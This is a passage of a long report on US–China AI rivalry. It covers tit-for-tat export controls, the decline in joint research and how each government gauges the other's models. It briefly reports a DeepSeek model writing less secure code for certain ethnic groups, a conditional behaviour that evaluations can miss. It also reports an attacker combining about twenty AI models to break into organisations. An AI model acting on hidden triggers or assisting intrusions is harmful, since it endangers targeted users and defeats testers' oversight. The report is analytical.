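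Ten days later, on 9 October, China's commerce ministry announced controls on rare earths (metals used in magnets, motors and electronics), lithium batteries and superhard materials. Under the rules described in Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), a factory outside China would have needed a Chinese licence from December to export certain magnets and parts if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The ministry also adopted its own 50% rule for subsidiaries, and would have reviewed sales case by case if the buyer made advanced chips or developed AI with potential military uses.

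President Trump immediately threatened to impose an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods and new controls on "critical software", and to cancel a planned meeting with Xi Jinping. The ministry replied by complaining about actions the United States had taken since the September trade talks in Madrid, including the affiliates rule, new Entity List entries and measures against Chinese shipping.

The meeting went ahead in South Korea on 30 October. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, China suspended its October controls for the same period, and Trump dropped the new tariff. But China kept the rare-earth licences it had introduced in April 2025, and the United States kept its earlier chip controls.

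### How one mistake echoes

Game theorists study exchanges like these with the prisoner's dilemma. In this version, two countries each choose, in every round, whether to stay open or restrict. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B stays open | B restricts |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays open** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A restricts** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the United States and China play a prisoner's dilemma only once, each does better by restricting access, whatever the other does. Both therefore restrict and get a payoff of 1, when each would have got 3 if both had stayed open. If they expect to play many more rounds, each can punish the other's restrictions later, so staying open can be the better choice.

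Tit-for-tat is the simplest strategy of this kind. A player cooperates first, then copies the other player's previous move. The strategy won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, against entries that were often far more elaborate.

Its weakness is that it can't correct a mistake. Suppose both countries play tit-for-tat and A restricts by accident in round 2:

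| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Open | Restrict (mistake) | Open | Restrict | Open | Restrict |
| **B** | Open | Open | Restrict | Open | Restrict | Open |

In round 3, B punishes A, while A stays open, as B had been earlier. In round 4, A punishes B for that punishment. They keep taking turns punishing each other, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 it used to get. The same thing happens if B wrongly believed that A had broken the cooperation.

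Only another mistake can break the cycle. If the country whose turn it is to restrict stays open by accident, both are open again and stay that way. If the country whose turn it is to stay open restricts by accident, both keep restricting until another mistake.

With repeated small errors, the players end up cooperating only half the time. Let *p* be the chance that a player cooperates in one round and *e* the chance that a player does the opposite of what it intended. A player cooperates in the next round if the other cooperated and it makes no error, or if the other restricted and it does make one:

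next *p* = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

Subtracting one half from both sides gives:

next *p* − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)(*p* − ½)

So the distance between *p* and one half shrinks by the same proportion every round. With an error rate of 1%, it shrinks by 2% a round. Players who began with full cooperation would cooperate about 75% of the time after 34 rounds and 57% after 100. Rarer errors slow the decline, but cooperation still falls toward 50%. In the long run each player averages 2.25 a round, the same as if both players chose by tossing coins.

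### How much to forgive

A more generous player always cooperates after cooperation and, with probability *g*, also cooperates after a restriction. If *g* is too low, one restriction sets off a long run of retaliation, and if it is too high, the rival can impose restrictions with little fear of a response. The best value of *g* is the highest at which the rival still gains nothing by exploiting this forgiveness.

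Suppose the rival restricts once and then goes back to cooperating. It gets 5 in the first round when it would have had 3, a gain of 2. In the next round it cooperates, and the generous player punishes it with probability 1 − *g*, which reduces its payoff from 3 to 0. The average loss is 3(1 − *g*). The restriction doesn't pay as long as:

2 ≤ 3(1 − *g*), which means *g* ≤ ⅓

A rival could also restrict in every round. It would then get 5 whenever the generous player forgave and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4*g*. That average is no higher than the 3 it gets from cooperating as long as *g* ≤ ½. The stricter limit applies, so the player should forgive one restriction in three. The mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied this strategy, called generous tit-for-tat, in 1992.

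Forgiving a third of restrictions makes a large difference. With the same 1% error rate, two players who do this cooperate about 97% of the time, because one mistake leads on average to two acts of retaliation before a player forgives.

The figure of one third depends entirely on the payoffs, so governments should not treat it as advice. If the temptation to restrict rose from 5 to 5.5, the best rate would fall to one sixth. Governments cannot measure such payoffs, and each has reasons to understate what it would lose from a fight.

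### Where the model fits badly

Neither the United States nor China acts as a single decision-maker. NeurIPS is a private foundation, and no American official had asked it to exclude Huawei, but CAST treated the foundation's rule as an American political act. The affiliates rule did come from the American government, which was also negotiating with China over trade, so Beijing had to judge whether Washington had changed its policy or one department had acted on its own. Such misjudgments are more likely when the two countries have fewer contacts, and far more dangerous if each side also fears an attack.

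Real restrictions last much longer than those in the model. In the game, a restriction ends after one round unless the player chooses it again. An export rule stays in force until somebody repeals it, and in the meantime companies hire compliance staff and domestic competitors gain an interest in keeping it. CAST was also harsher than a tit-for-tat player, who would have restored full recognition as soon as NeurIPS restored its old rule. NeurIPS accepted the punishment and did not retaliate, much as theorists of contrition recommend.

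The payoffs from these restrictions may not form a prisoner's dilemma. Some American officials think the United States is better off if China cannot buy the best chips, even if China retaliates. Some Chinese officials want domestic suppliers to replace American ones whatever Washington does. Tit-for-tat, even a forgiving version, would help only where both governments prefer mutual openness to mutual restriction.

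Governments can also choose how large a response to make, whereas a player in the game can only restrict or stay open. The affiliates rule covered companies connected to listed ones. Mayer Brown points out that China's October controls covered a wide range of commercial goods, whether or not they had a national security use. Governments that answer each measure with a larger one can escalate much faster than tit-for-tat players, whose retaliation never grows.

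### Which steps were retaliation?

A measure is more likely to be retaliation if it comes soon after the rival's, copies its design, or comes with an official statement linking the two, though none of these signs is conclusive. Chinese officials can hardly have written the October 2025 announcements, with their technical annexes and a licensing system for goods made abroad, in the ten days after the American affiliates rule. They had probably prepared most of the material earlier and kept it ready. The affiliates rule would then explain the timing, and probably the 50% clause, better than it explains the rest of the announcements. The ministry's account fits this reading, because its spokesman mentioned both the American rule and the risk of goods being diverted to military users.

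| Step | What came before | How much was retaliation? |
|---|---|---|
| China restricts exports of recommendation algorithms, August 2020 | Trump's order to sell TikTok, two weeks earlier | Probably most of it |
| US affiliates rule, September 2025 | Listed companies buying through subsidiaries | Very little |
| China's rare-earth controls, October 2025 | Affiliates rule, ten days earlier | The timing and perhaps the 50% clause |
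| Trump's threat of a 100% tariff, October 2025 | Rare-earth controls, a day earlier | All of it |
| CCF's boycott and CAST's penalties, March 2026 | NeurIPS handbook, two to four days earlier | Nearly all of it |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to ten American companies, June 2026 | The Pentagon's listing of Alibaba and Baidu, two weeks earlier | Probably most of it |
| China's talks on limiting foreign access to its models, June and July 2026 | The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Some; officials also feared what Mythos could do |

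Many of the most important restrictions are missing from this table because they were not responses to a specific measure by the other side. The American chip controls of October 2022 were motivated by concern about China's military and its progress in AI. The bans on DeepSeek's app were about data, and Beijing's travel limits for AI engineers were mainly about keeping knowledge at home.

Retaliation explains the sudden exchanges of restrictions, such as those of October 2025 and March 2026, better than it explains the long-term trend, because the chip controls would remain even if both governments stopped retaliating.

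### Escalation often stops

Several of these restrictions were brief. NeurIPS withdrew its rule in four days and the IEEE in less than a week. Commerce lifted its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after 18 days. The ban on ZTE lasted about three months. The autumn 2025 exchange, the second that year, ended in a truce after a month. In the spring, China had restricted exports of some rare earths and the United States had temporarily restricted exports of aircraft parts and chip design software, before talks in London eased the dispute.

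In most of these cases, the people who could reverse the measure were also under pressure to do so. NeurIPS stood to lose reviewers and authors it could not easily replace. American manufacturers needed Chinese magnets, and Trump could suspend the affiliates rule without asking Congress. By contrast, the NASA scientists who lose joint projects because of the Wolf Amendment cannot change it, and Congress has kept it since 2011.

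A quick reversal does not restore people's earlier confidence. After the apology, Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, wrote that researchers could not always tie their destiny to rules made by others. Both governments could also reinstate the suspended rules of autumn 2025 in far less time than they took to write them.

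## What happens to research and innovation when ties are cut?

Since 2018, scientists have lost funding, citations and partners because of tension between the United States and China, and joint papers have become a smaller share of AI research. The measured losses are mostly modest. The best-measured are in medicine and biology, so they are only a rough guide to how a deeper break would affect AI.

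### Joint papers: a smaller share of a larger total

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025. They describe a research network in which Western countries led until 2009, China then rose, collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, and a split followed. China now publishes the most, but the United States still has more influence over the network's structure. Marina Zhang, who led the study, told The Wire China that the US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian think tank ASPI, gives the same peak year for collaboration in critical technologies in general. Zhang's team used the Web of Science database, which covers journals better than AI's main conferences.

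American and Chinese researchers are still writing AI papers together. Knight, a reporter at *Wired*, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to count US–China collaborations at NeurIPS. The count was 134 of 4,497 papers in 2024 and 141 of 5,290 in 2025. Joint papers rose by 5%, but the conference grew by 18%, so their share fell from 2.98% to 2.67%.

Much of the growth in AI research comes from China. In 2022 Chinese researchers published 42,524 AI articles and American researchers published 12,642, according to the US government's science statistics office (NCSES, 2024). A Chinese scientist may write as many papers with Americans as before while writing far more with colleagues at home. China therefore remained the leading AI research partner of the United States, Britain and the European Union, according to *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), which reports on an analysis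 of data up to 2024 by the company Digital Science.

Whether US–China research collaboration had begun to shrink by 2021 also depends on the database used. Joint papers across all sciences fell by 5% that year, but ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, found no such fall in AI. Stanford's AI Index counted 2.1% more joint AI papers in 2021, the smallest rise since 2010, so collaboration was no longer growing quickly.

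Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, corrected for the size of each country's research output. They took almost 2 million AI papers and counted how many each pair of countries wrote together in each year. Then they generated random networks in which every country kept, on average, its total number of collaborations and its number of partner countries, but the partners themselves were random. For each pair they calculated:

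z = (actual joint papers − average in the random networks) ÷ standard deviation in the random networks

A score above 2 means two countries work together much more than their size would predict. In 2021, for instance, France wrote 198 papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia. But those 52 were 15% of Tunisia's international papers, while the 198 were 5% of Italy's, so France's tie with Tunisia was stronger relative to size.

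American and Chinese researchers worked together less than random networks predicted, and the gap widened between 2000 and 2021 even as the number of joint papers rose. They also cited each other less than expected. Recent policy cannot explain all of the gap, which was already growing in the 2000s, long before the chip controls. The random networks leave out distance and language, and they assume that two very large producers of papers will work together a great deal. The data on AI papers also end in 2021, before most of the restrictions in this field.

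More recent data come from *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences. Between 2020 and 2024, the United States and China accounted for about 12.4% of international collaboration, more than any other pair of countries. Their share was only about 8% in machine learning, the subfield closest to frontier models, where Americans worked more with British and German researchers. International collaboration of every kind also dropped sharply in machine learning, and the researchers speculate that worsening US–China relations were a cause.

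Missing data may better explain part of that drop. The researchers' records list no affiliation for the first author of the paper on BERT, a famous Google language model. A paper with no listed affiliations cannot be counted as international or corporate. The measured share of machine learning papers with a company author fell to 11.4% in the same years, which is hard to believe given how heavily Google and Meta were publishing.

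The pandemic makes all these dates harder to interpret. Scientific American reported that joint US–China articles across the sciences declined between 2017 and 2023, and Zhang told the magazine that the pandemic had made the decline worse. Scientists who cannot travel start fewer projects together, even when their governments are on good terms.

### American scientists with Chinese co-authors

The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022. Its stated purpose was to counter economic espionage, but it brought many cases against academics, often over undisclosed Chinese funding. A number of these cases collapsed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, began its own investigations in August 2018. By July 2021 the disclosed cases involved 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and 90% concerned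 China.

Far more scientists had worked with Chinese colleagues without being accused of anything. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all from other countries. The table gives average citations to the papers a scientist published in one year.

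| | 2015–2018 | 2019–2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had Chinese co-authors | 383.8 | 147.4 | −62% |
| Had only other foreign co-authors | 114.0 | 47.9 | −58% |

Citations fell in both groups mainly because newer papers have had less time to collect them. If the first group's citations had fallen by the same proportion as the second's, they would have ended at about 161. They instead ended at 147, roughly 9% lower. The study of American biochemists after 1914 used the same method, known as difference-in-differences.

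With controls for ethnicity, earlier productivity and lasting differences between individuals, citations to the scientists' work, a measure of its influence, fell by about 10%. The number of biomedical papers they published fell by only about 2%.

In interviews, twelve scientists reported less NIH money, fewer students and collaborators from China, and a reluctance to start new projects with Chinese institutions. Several had moved to other topics, which made them somewhat less productive. The scientists could not easily replace their Chinese collaborators with people in other countries.

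The investigations probably caused a good part of the loss, though the pandemic is again the main reason for doubt. China's strict Covid rules could have hurt researchers with Chinese partners more than those with partners elsewhere. But the gap first appeared in 2019, before the pandemic, and it was widest in fields that depended heavily on NIH money and on work with China, which the pandemic does not obviously explain.

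Funding was also harder to get in other sciences. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 American scientists and engineers who had Chinese co-authors with 13,685 similar ones who had foreign co-authors from other countries. After 2019, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than expected from the comparison group. By the end of 2021, 92% of the first group were still publishing, against 95% of the second. Scientists of Asian descent made up 56% of the group with Chinese co-authors but 64% of those who stopped publishing. The study counts anyone who published nothing for three years as having stopped, so the count includes people who left for companies that keep their research private.

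Some scientists changed research topics. Gang Chen, an MIT professor whom the Justice Department charged in 2021 and cleared a year later, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Scientists who changed topics more lost less funding on average, but this was not true of scientists who worked in the most sensitive fields, were of Asian descent or were early in their careers. This comparison is weaker than the one for funding as a whole, because scientists chose whether to switch, and those with the best prospects in other fields may have been the most willing.

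Part of the funding loss may reflect fewer applications, since surveys found that some senior scientists had stopped seeking federal grants. Reviewers' attitudes probably contributed as well. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed American policymakers and scientists research proposals that were identical except for where a key collaborator worked. Both groups were less willing to support a proposal when the collaborator was in China than when the collaborator was in Germany. Many, including Asian scientists, moved from full to conditional support. This is the cleanest causal evidence in the field, though no actual grants depended on the answers.

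### Chinese scientists with American co-authors

The China Initiative also affected scientists in China. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-authors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2024) used the publication database Scopus to follow Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans before the initiative began. The average quality of both their papers and their co-authors fell. They worked less with Americans and shifted towards more basic research. The study covers science in general, and its later years overlap with the pandemic.

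Economists at the US National Bureau of Economic Research used researchers' CVs and publications to study how rising tension affected both countries, and found more mixed results. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became about 15% less likely to attend an American PhD programme, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. More of them went to other English-speaking countries. Chemistry World's *US–China tensions appear to be damaging countries’ science, analysis finds* reported that the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States also fell.

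In the same years, scientists in China began citing American research much less, while Americans cited Chinese research as much as before. The economists found no sign that this lowered the average productivity of researchers in China. Their result is compatible with the one on Chinese researchers who had American partners. Most scientists in China never had any, so even a serious loss for the minority who did could be hardly visible in the national average.

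The fall in Chinese citations also makes the study of NIH investigations harder to interpret. American scientists with Chinese co-authors presumably had more readers in China than their colleagues. If those readers stopped citing American work for political reasons, the scientists' citation counts would fall even if their research was as good as before.

### Have leading Chinese researchers left?

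Most of the top Chinese AI researchers who were working in the United States in 2019 have stayed. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) started from a sample of 675 authors at NeurIPS 2019, of whom 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Among the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were still doctoral students or postdocs.

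With only 100 people, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. Even at the low end, the share who stayed would be high after six years of visa trouble, espionage cases and a pandemic. But a few departures can matter a lot. One of the ten who left was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to found Moonshot, the developer of Kimi.

The figures also don't count students who never came. In the 2019 sample, 59% of authors worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. In a similar sample from 2022, 42% worked at American institutions and 28% at Chinese ones. Over the same period, the share of authors of Chinese origin rose from 29% to nearly half, and more of them were staying in China. A professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua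 or Peking University. Some of this would have happened without any tension between the two countries, because a young researcher can now do frontier work in Beijing or Hangzhou.

### Open models and the chip controls

Restrictions may also change how the excluded side does its research. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, argue that developers who can't be sure of getting chips or closed models have more reason to use open ones. They tested this with activity on GitHub around four American policy events:

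- the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, which subsidises American chip factories
- the first controls on advanced AI chips, on 7 October 2022
- the wider controls of 17 October 2023
- the further controls of 2 December 2024

Jin's team counted forks, which are personal copies of a repository that developers usually make to study or change the code. In the weeks around the events, repositories related to language models gained an average of 0.143 extra forks a week from China-associated activity and 0.012 from US-associated activity, compared with the week before each event. The difference was largest around the export controls. The team also tracked repositories unrelated to generative AI, to allow for general changes in activity on the site.

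The country figures are much less precise than they look. Jin and colleagues did not know where the developers were, so they used the time of day, assigning every fork up to and including hour 17 to China and every later one to the United States. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, in which the hours assigned to China include the working day in India and most of Europe, as well as the morning in New York.

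The Chinese period is also three times as long, at 18 hours against six. If forking rose evenly around the world and around the clock, the Chinese series would rise three times as much. The measured rise was about 12 times as large, so the length of the period can explain only part of the gap, leaving a difference of about fourfold per hour.

Other events around the same dates may also have affected activity. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last set of controls, and developers would have copied related code even without the controls. The week before the October 2022 controls included most of China's National Day holiday, so Chinese activity was likely to rise afterwards anyway. The comparison with other repositories should remove most of the holiday effect, but not the effect of a popular new model.

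Chinese government plans had promoted open-source software for years before the controls, and giving models away was also a quick way for Chinese companies to win foreign users. Jin and colleagues therefore describe only an association between American restrictions and Chinese openness. Their results are consistent with the controls having strengthened an existing trend.

They found a similar shift in research topics. After the October 2022 controls, the number of papers on saving computation grew faster among Chinese researchers than among Americans. These papers cover methods such as compressing models, fine-tuning only a small part of them, and running them on phones. DeepSeek's work with weaker chips makes it plausible that scarcity contributed to the shift. But the comparison counts papers instead of measuring their share of each country's AI research. If Chinese AI research as a whole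 grew faster than American research, the gap would have widened even if Chinese scientists were no more interested in efficiency than before.

Researchers still build on models from both countries. American and Chinese scientists mention Chinese open models in their papers at broadly similar rates, and Knight counted 106 Chinese papers at NeurIPS in which Llama appeared. Outside developers also improve the models that companies release. Jin's team looked at 1,792 adaptations of American and Chinese open models, and the best repeatedly matched or beat the official versions on standard tests, especially among small models. A ban on foreign open models would cut researchers off from both the originals and these improvements.

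American patents, by contrast, often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude, but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek. Researchers at American companies do mention Chinese models in papers, so Jin and colleagues suspect that the companies use these models but avoid saying so in legal documents. That is plausible, since few companies have publicly admitted using them. Publication delays may also contribute. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, so an invention based on DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, would probably not appear before the second half of 2026.

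### Who loses more?

A cut can reduce the world's knowledge and still improve one country's relative position. Suppose the United States and China each produce 100 useful results a year, and a cut reduces American output by 5% and Chinese output by 10%. Together they now produce 185 results instead of 200, but the United States is slightly ahead. An official who cares mainly about the lead might accept that loss. If the losses were reversed, the United States would produce fewer results and fall behind China.

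Cutting ties very probably reduces the total knowledge produced. Jia and colleagues compared the growth of different fields in the United States and China with growth in 48 other countries. The fields that the NIH investigations had hurt most grew more slowly than the others in both the United States and China. This is only a correlation, but it fits the losses among individual scientists on both sides. I know of no study that found a compensating gain in research elsewhere.

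It is much harder to judge how cutting ties would change the two countries' relative positions. China has more to lose where the quality of its research depends on American partners, as the study of Chinese researchers with American co-authors suggests. The United States has more researchers to lose, because many of its researchers studied in China and no comparable group of Americans works there. In the 2019 NeurIPS sample, 27% of researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, almost as many as the 31% who had taken it in the United States.

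China is also finding other partners. Gallo and colleagues found that India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan had moved towards China in AI research and away from the United States by 2021. Britain and Germany had moved the other way, while France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel had drawn closer to both. The United States still had unusually strong ties to 46 countries, compared with China's 17.

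The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy, argues in *China's Evolving Strategy for International Science and Technology Cooperation* that broad American barriers would push talented researchers towards China, but concedes that China's political controls and data rules make many foreigners hesitate. ASPI is more favourable to restrictions and sees the decline in joint research as a sign that policies against Chinese exploitation of foreign science are working. Studies of research output can't settle this disagreement, because they measure lost papers, grants and citations but not any thefts or military uses that the policies prevented.

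On balance, the evidence suggests that the United States loses at least as much as China when joint projects and the movement of researchers are cut back. American scientists struggled to replace their Chinese partners, while average productivity in China seems to have held up. Neither effect is large compared with China's own growth. Chinese institutions' share of NeurIPS authors rose by 17 percentage points in three years, and no plausible change in co-authorship could have prevented that.

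These losses are also small compared with those after the First World War, when American biochemists, who had lost access to German journals, produced about a third less. American and Chinese scientists have mostly lost partners and funding, but they can still read each other's work. Closing repositories or ending publication would therefore probably damage research much more than the restrictions on joint projects have so far.

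## How does each country learn what the other's AI can do?

Each government also learns a good deal about the other's AI from the papers and repositories that researchers rely on. No single source covers what the systems can do, who builds them and how people use them. For example, an engineer who downloads a model can measure its abilities but can't see who else uses it. Army purchase records show who supplied a product, without showing how well it works.

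The last column of this table assumes that both governments end research exchanges and stop developers from sharing new models and code with the other country.

| Channel | What it shows | What it misses | After a broad cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and technical reports | Methods, test scores, who works on what | Failed attempts, total costs, secret work | Narrows |
| Downloadable weights | Abilities, size, safeguards | Training data, hidden behaviour, users | Closes for new models; old copies remain |
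| Official evaluations | Scores that allow comparison between countries | Any model the testers can't run | Narrows |
| Conferences and personal contacts | Which ideas researchers take seriously | Whatever employers keep secret | Mostly closes |
| Job moves | Practical knowledge, including what failed | Anything after the person left | Narrows |
| Company filings | Revenue, spending, owners | Technical detail, most private companies | Survives |
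| Military procurement notices | What armed forces buy, and from whom | Secret purchases, performance | Survives if the buyer keeps publishing |
| Chip and energy data | An upper limit on computing power | What the computers are doing | Chip data narrow; satellite images survive |
| Espionage | Plans, unreleased models | Context; outsiders can rarely check it | Survives, and probably grows |

Energy data need the most interpretation. Suppose satellite images of a data centre's electrical equipment suggest a supply of 100 megawatts. An Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of cooling and networking, so the site could run about 70,000 of them. Each performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. Over 90 days, that allows:

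70,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations

That is a little under half of what xAI used for Grok 4. An analyst would still not know whether the site was training a model or answering customers' questions.

Chip sales are a less reliable guide to what Chinese AI can do than they were before the export controls. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of controlled chips. Smugglers try to avoid leaving the kind of record that Nvidia has for each legal sale.

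### What American testers find in Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models and publishes the results. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. It first reproduced some of Z.ai's own scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

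Zhipu had ranked GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. CAISI has a private test in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it, well below even the older Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Developers can't tune a model to a test they have never seen, so private tests are a useful check on advertised results.

The choice of tests mattered even more for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI (2026) estimated about eight months. CAISI chose its tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so the two estimates probably differed because they were based on different tests.

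To combine many tests into one measure, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, then finds the values that best fit the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI then converts ability to a points scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. To estimate the lag, CAISI looked for an earlier American model of similar ability and found GPT-5, released about eight months before V4 Pro.

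Other estimates differ. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which found that recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on hacking tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a nine-month lag. Hugging Face's estimate is two to five months. Everyone can download the same models, but the estimates vary so much that officials can find one to support almost any policy.

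Testing can also miss behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. Lohn cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. A tester who didn't think to mention those groups would have missed this.

Testers learn less about a model when they don't have its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but planned to release the weights later that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the testers to a few experiments, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. If China's draft export rules left foreigners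 with only API access to the country's strongest models, most evaluations might be limited in the same way.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in a statement from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, that the result proved American AI "dominates". CAISI explains its methods in enough detail for others to check much of its work, but foreign readers have reason to treat its headline findings with some caution.

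### What China can see of American AI

Chinese testers mostly have to use proxy accounts to reach the best American models. Anyone who distils a model through these accounts also learns what it does well. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has published rankings that include American models. It would struggle to keep the rankings current without some form of API access.

American developers publish long reports on how their new models perform, including on dangerous tasks, but say much less about how they built them. OpenAI set the pattern in March 2023, when it withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training data, citing competition and safety. It is therefore easier for Chinese engineers to learn what an American model can do than how to make one. DeepSeek's reports have generally been more informative about methods.

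Anthropic's Mythos was harder to judge because the company offered it only to selected organisations. Lohn told the commission in April 2026 that if China wanted to know what Mythos could do, "they have to steal it". That was an overstatement by July, when CAISI included an early version of Mythos in its public report on GLM-5.2. The early version scored 57% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. The scores didn't show which flaws Mythos had found in real software, but Lohn thought the American companies' lists of thousands of such flaws were a tempting target for spies.

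China has more first-hand knowledge of American laboratories than the United States has of Chinese ones. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, reports that the number of Chinese students in the United States peaked at 372,000 in 2019. His figures imply about 266,000 in 2024–25, including almost 63,000 in mathematics and computer science. Fewer than 1,000 Americans were studying in China in 2024. Chinese graduates who go home know how American laboratories work. One of them, Yao Shunyu, was a researcher at OpenAI before Tencent appointed him its chief AI scientist in December 2025.

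The American government also publishes budgets, audits and congressional testimony, including Lohn's, and Chinese readers follow this material. In September 2026 the Chinese site Huxiu published a long translation of a report on Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The translation's introduction called the report a product of confrontational thinking and told readers to treat it as a guide to how American hawks see China. Readers who learn about American policy mainly from such reports may well overestimate how united Washington is.

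Beijing publishes few assessments of American AI, so outsiders can't easily tell how accurate its assessments are. Chinese officials' reported alarm about Mythos is a rare exception. The alarm was reasonable given the test scores, but the reports don't show whether the officials had better information than the public.

### How blocking a network can make it harder to watch

Some of these channels run through services that one government can control. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how such control becomes a source of power. People tend to join the service that everyone else already uses, so a few "hubs" carry most of a network's traffic. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, after a prison designed so that a guard could observe every cell. It can also deny others access,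 the chokepoint effect. To do either, it needs suitable laws and agencies as well as a hub on its territory.

The main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions and handled more than 6.5 billion messages a year. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury demanded SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. SWIFT found this hard to resist because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. In 2012 European and American pressure forced SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. When Washington threatened to have Iran cut off again in 2018, European politicians began to discuss building their own payment channels.

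Blocking a country's access to a network can make that country harder to monitor, because a bank that moves to another system, for example, no longer leaves records in the old one. Farrell and Newman argue that targeted countries will look for alternatives, which "might potentially weaken" the network over time. But hubs are hard to replace, and SWIFT remained dominant after it disconnected Iran. The United States collected enormous amounts of intelligence from the internet but refrained from using its hold over it to cut others off, partly because it thought open networks served American interests.

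AI companies face a similar choice. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who combined about twenty AI models to break into real organisations' systems. Americans know how the operation worked because the attacker used Anthropic's models. When Anthropic closes such an account, it stops some harm, but the attacker can switch to a Chinese model on private hardware, where no American company will see what they do.

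Hugging Face also gives the United States information that a cutoff would reduce. CAISI used Hugging Face downloads to judge how widely people had adopted Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. The model had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had in its first month. If Washington made Hugging Face remove Chinese models, American analysts would have to rely on figures from Alibaba's ModelScope.

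The United States has not cut off China's access to open-source software, but MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes a longstanding fear in China that American export controls would extend to it. Chinese developers depended heavily on PyTorch and TensorFlow, American toolkits for building AI models, so the government supported domestic toolkits from Baidu and Huawei, as well as the code-hosting platform Gitee.

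Open weights fit the theory less well. Farrell and Newman note that the oil market has too many sellers for any government to control it from one place. Similarly, too many people hold copies of published weights. An American ban on using Chinese models need not stop CAISI from testing them, as long as Chinese developers keep publishing the weights.

### The Chinese databases that closed in 2023

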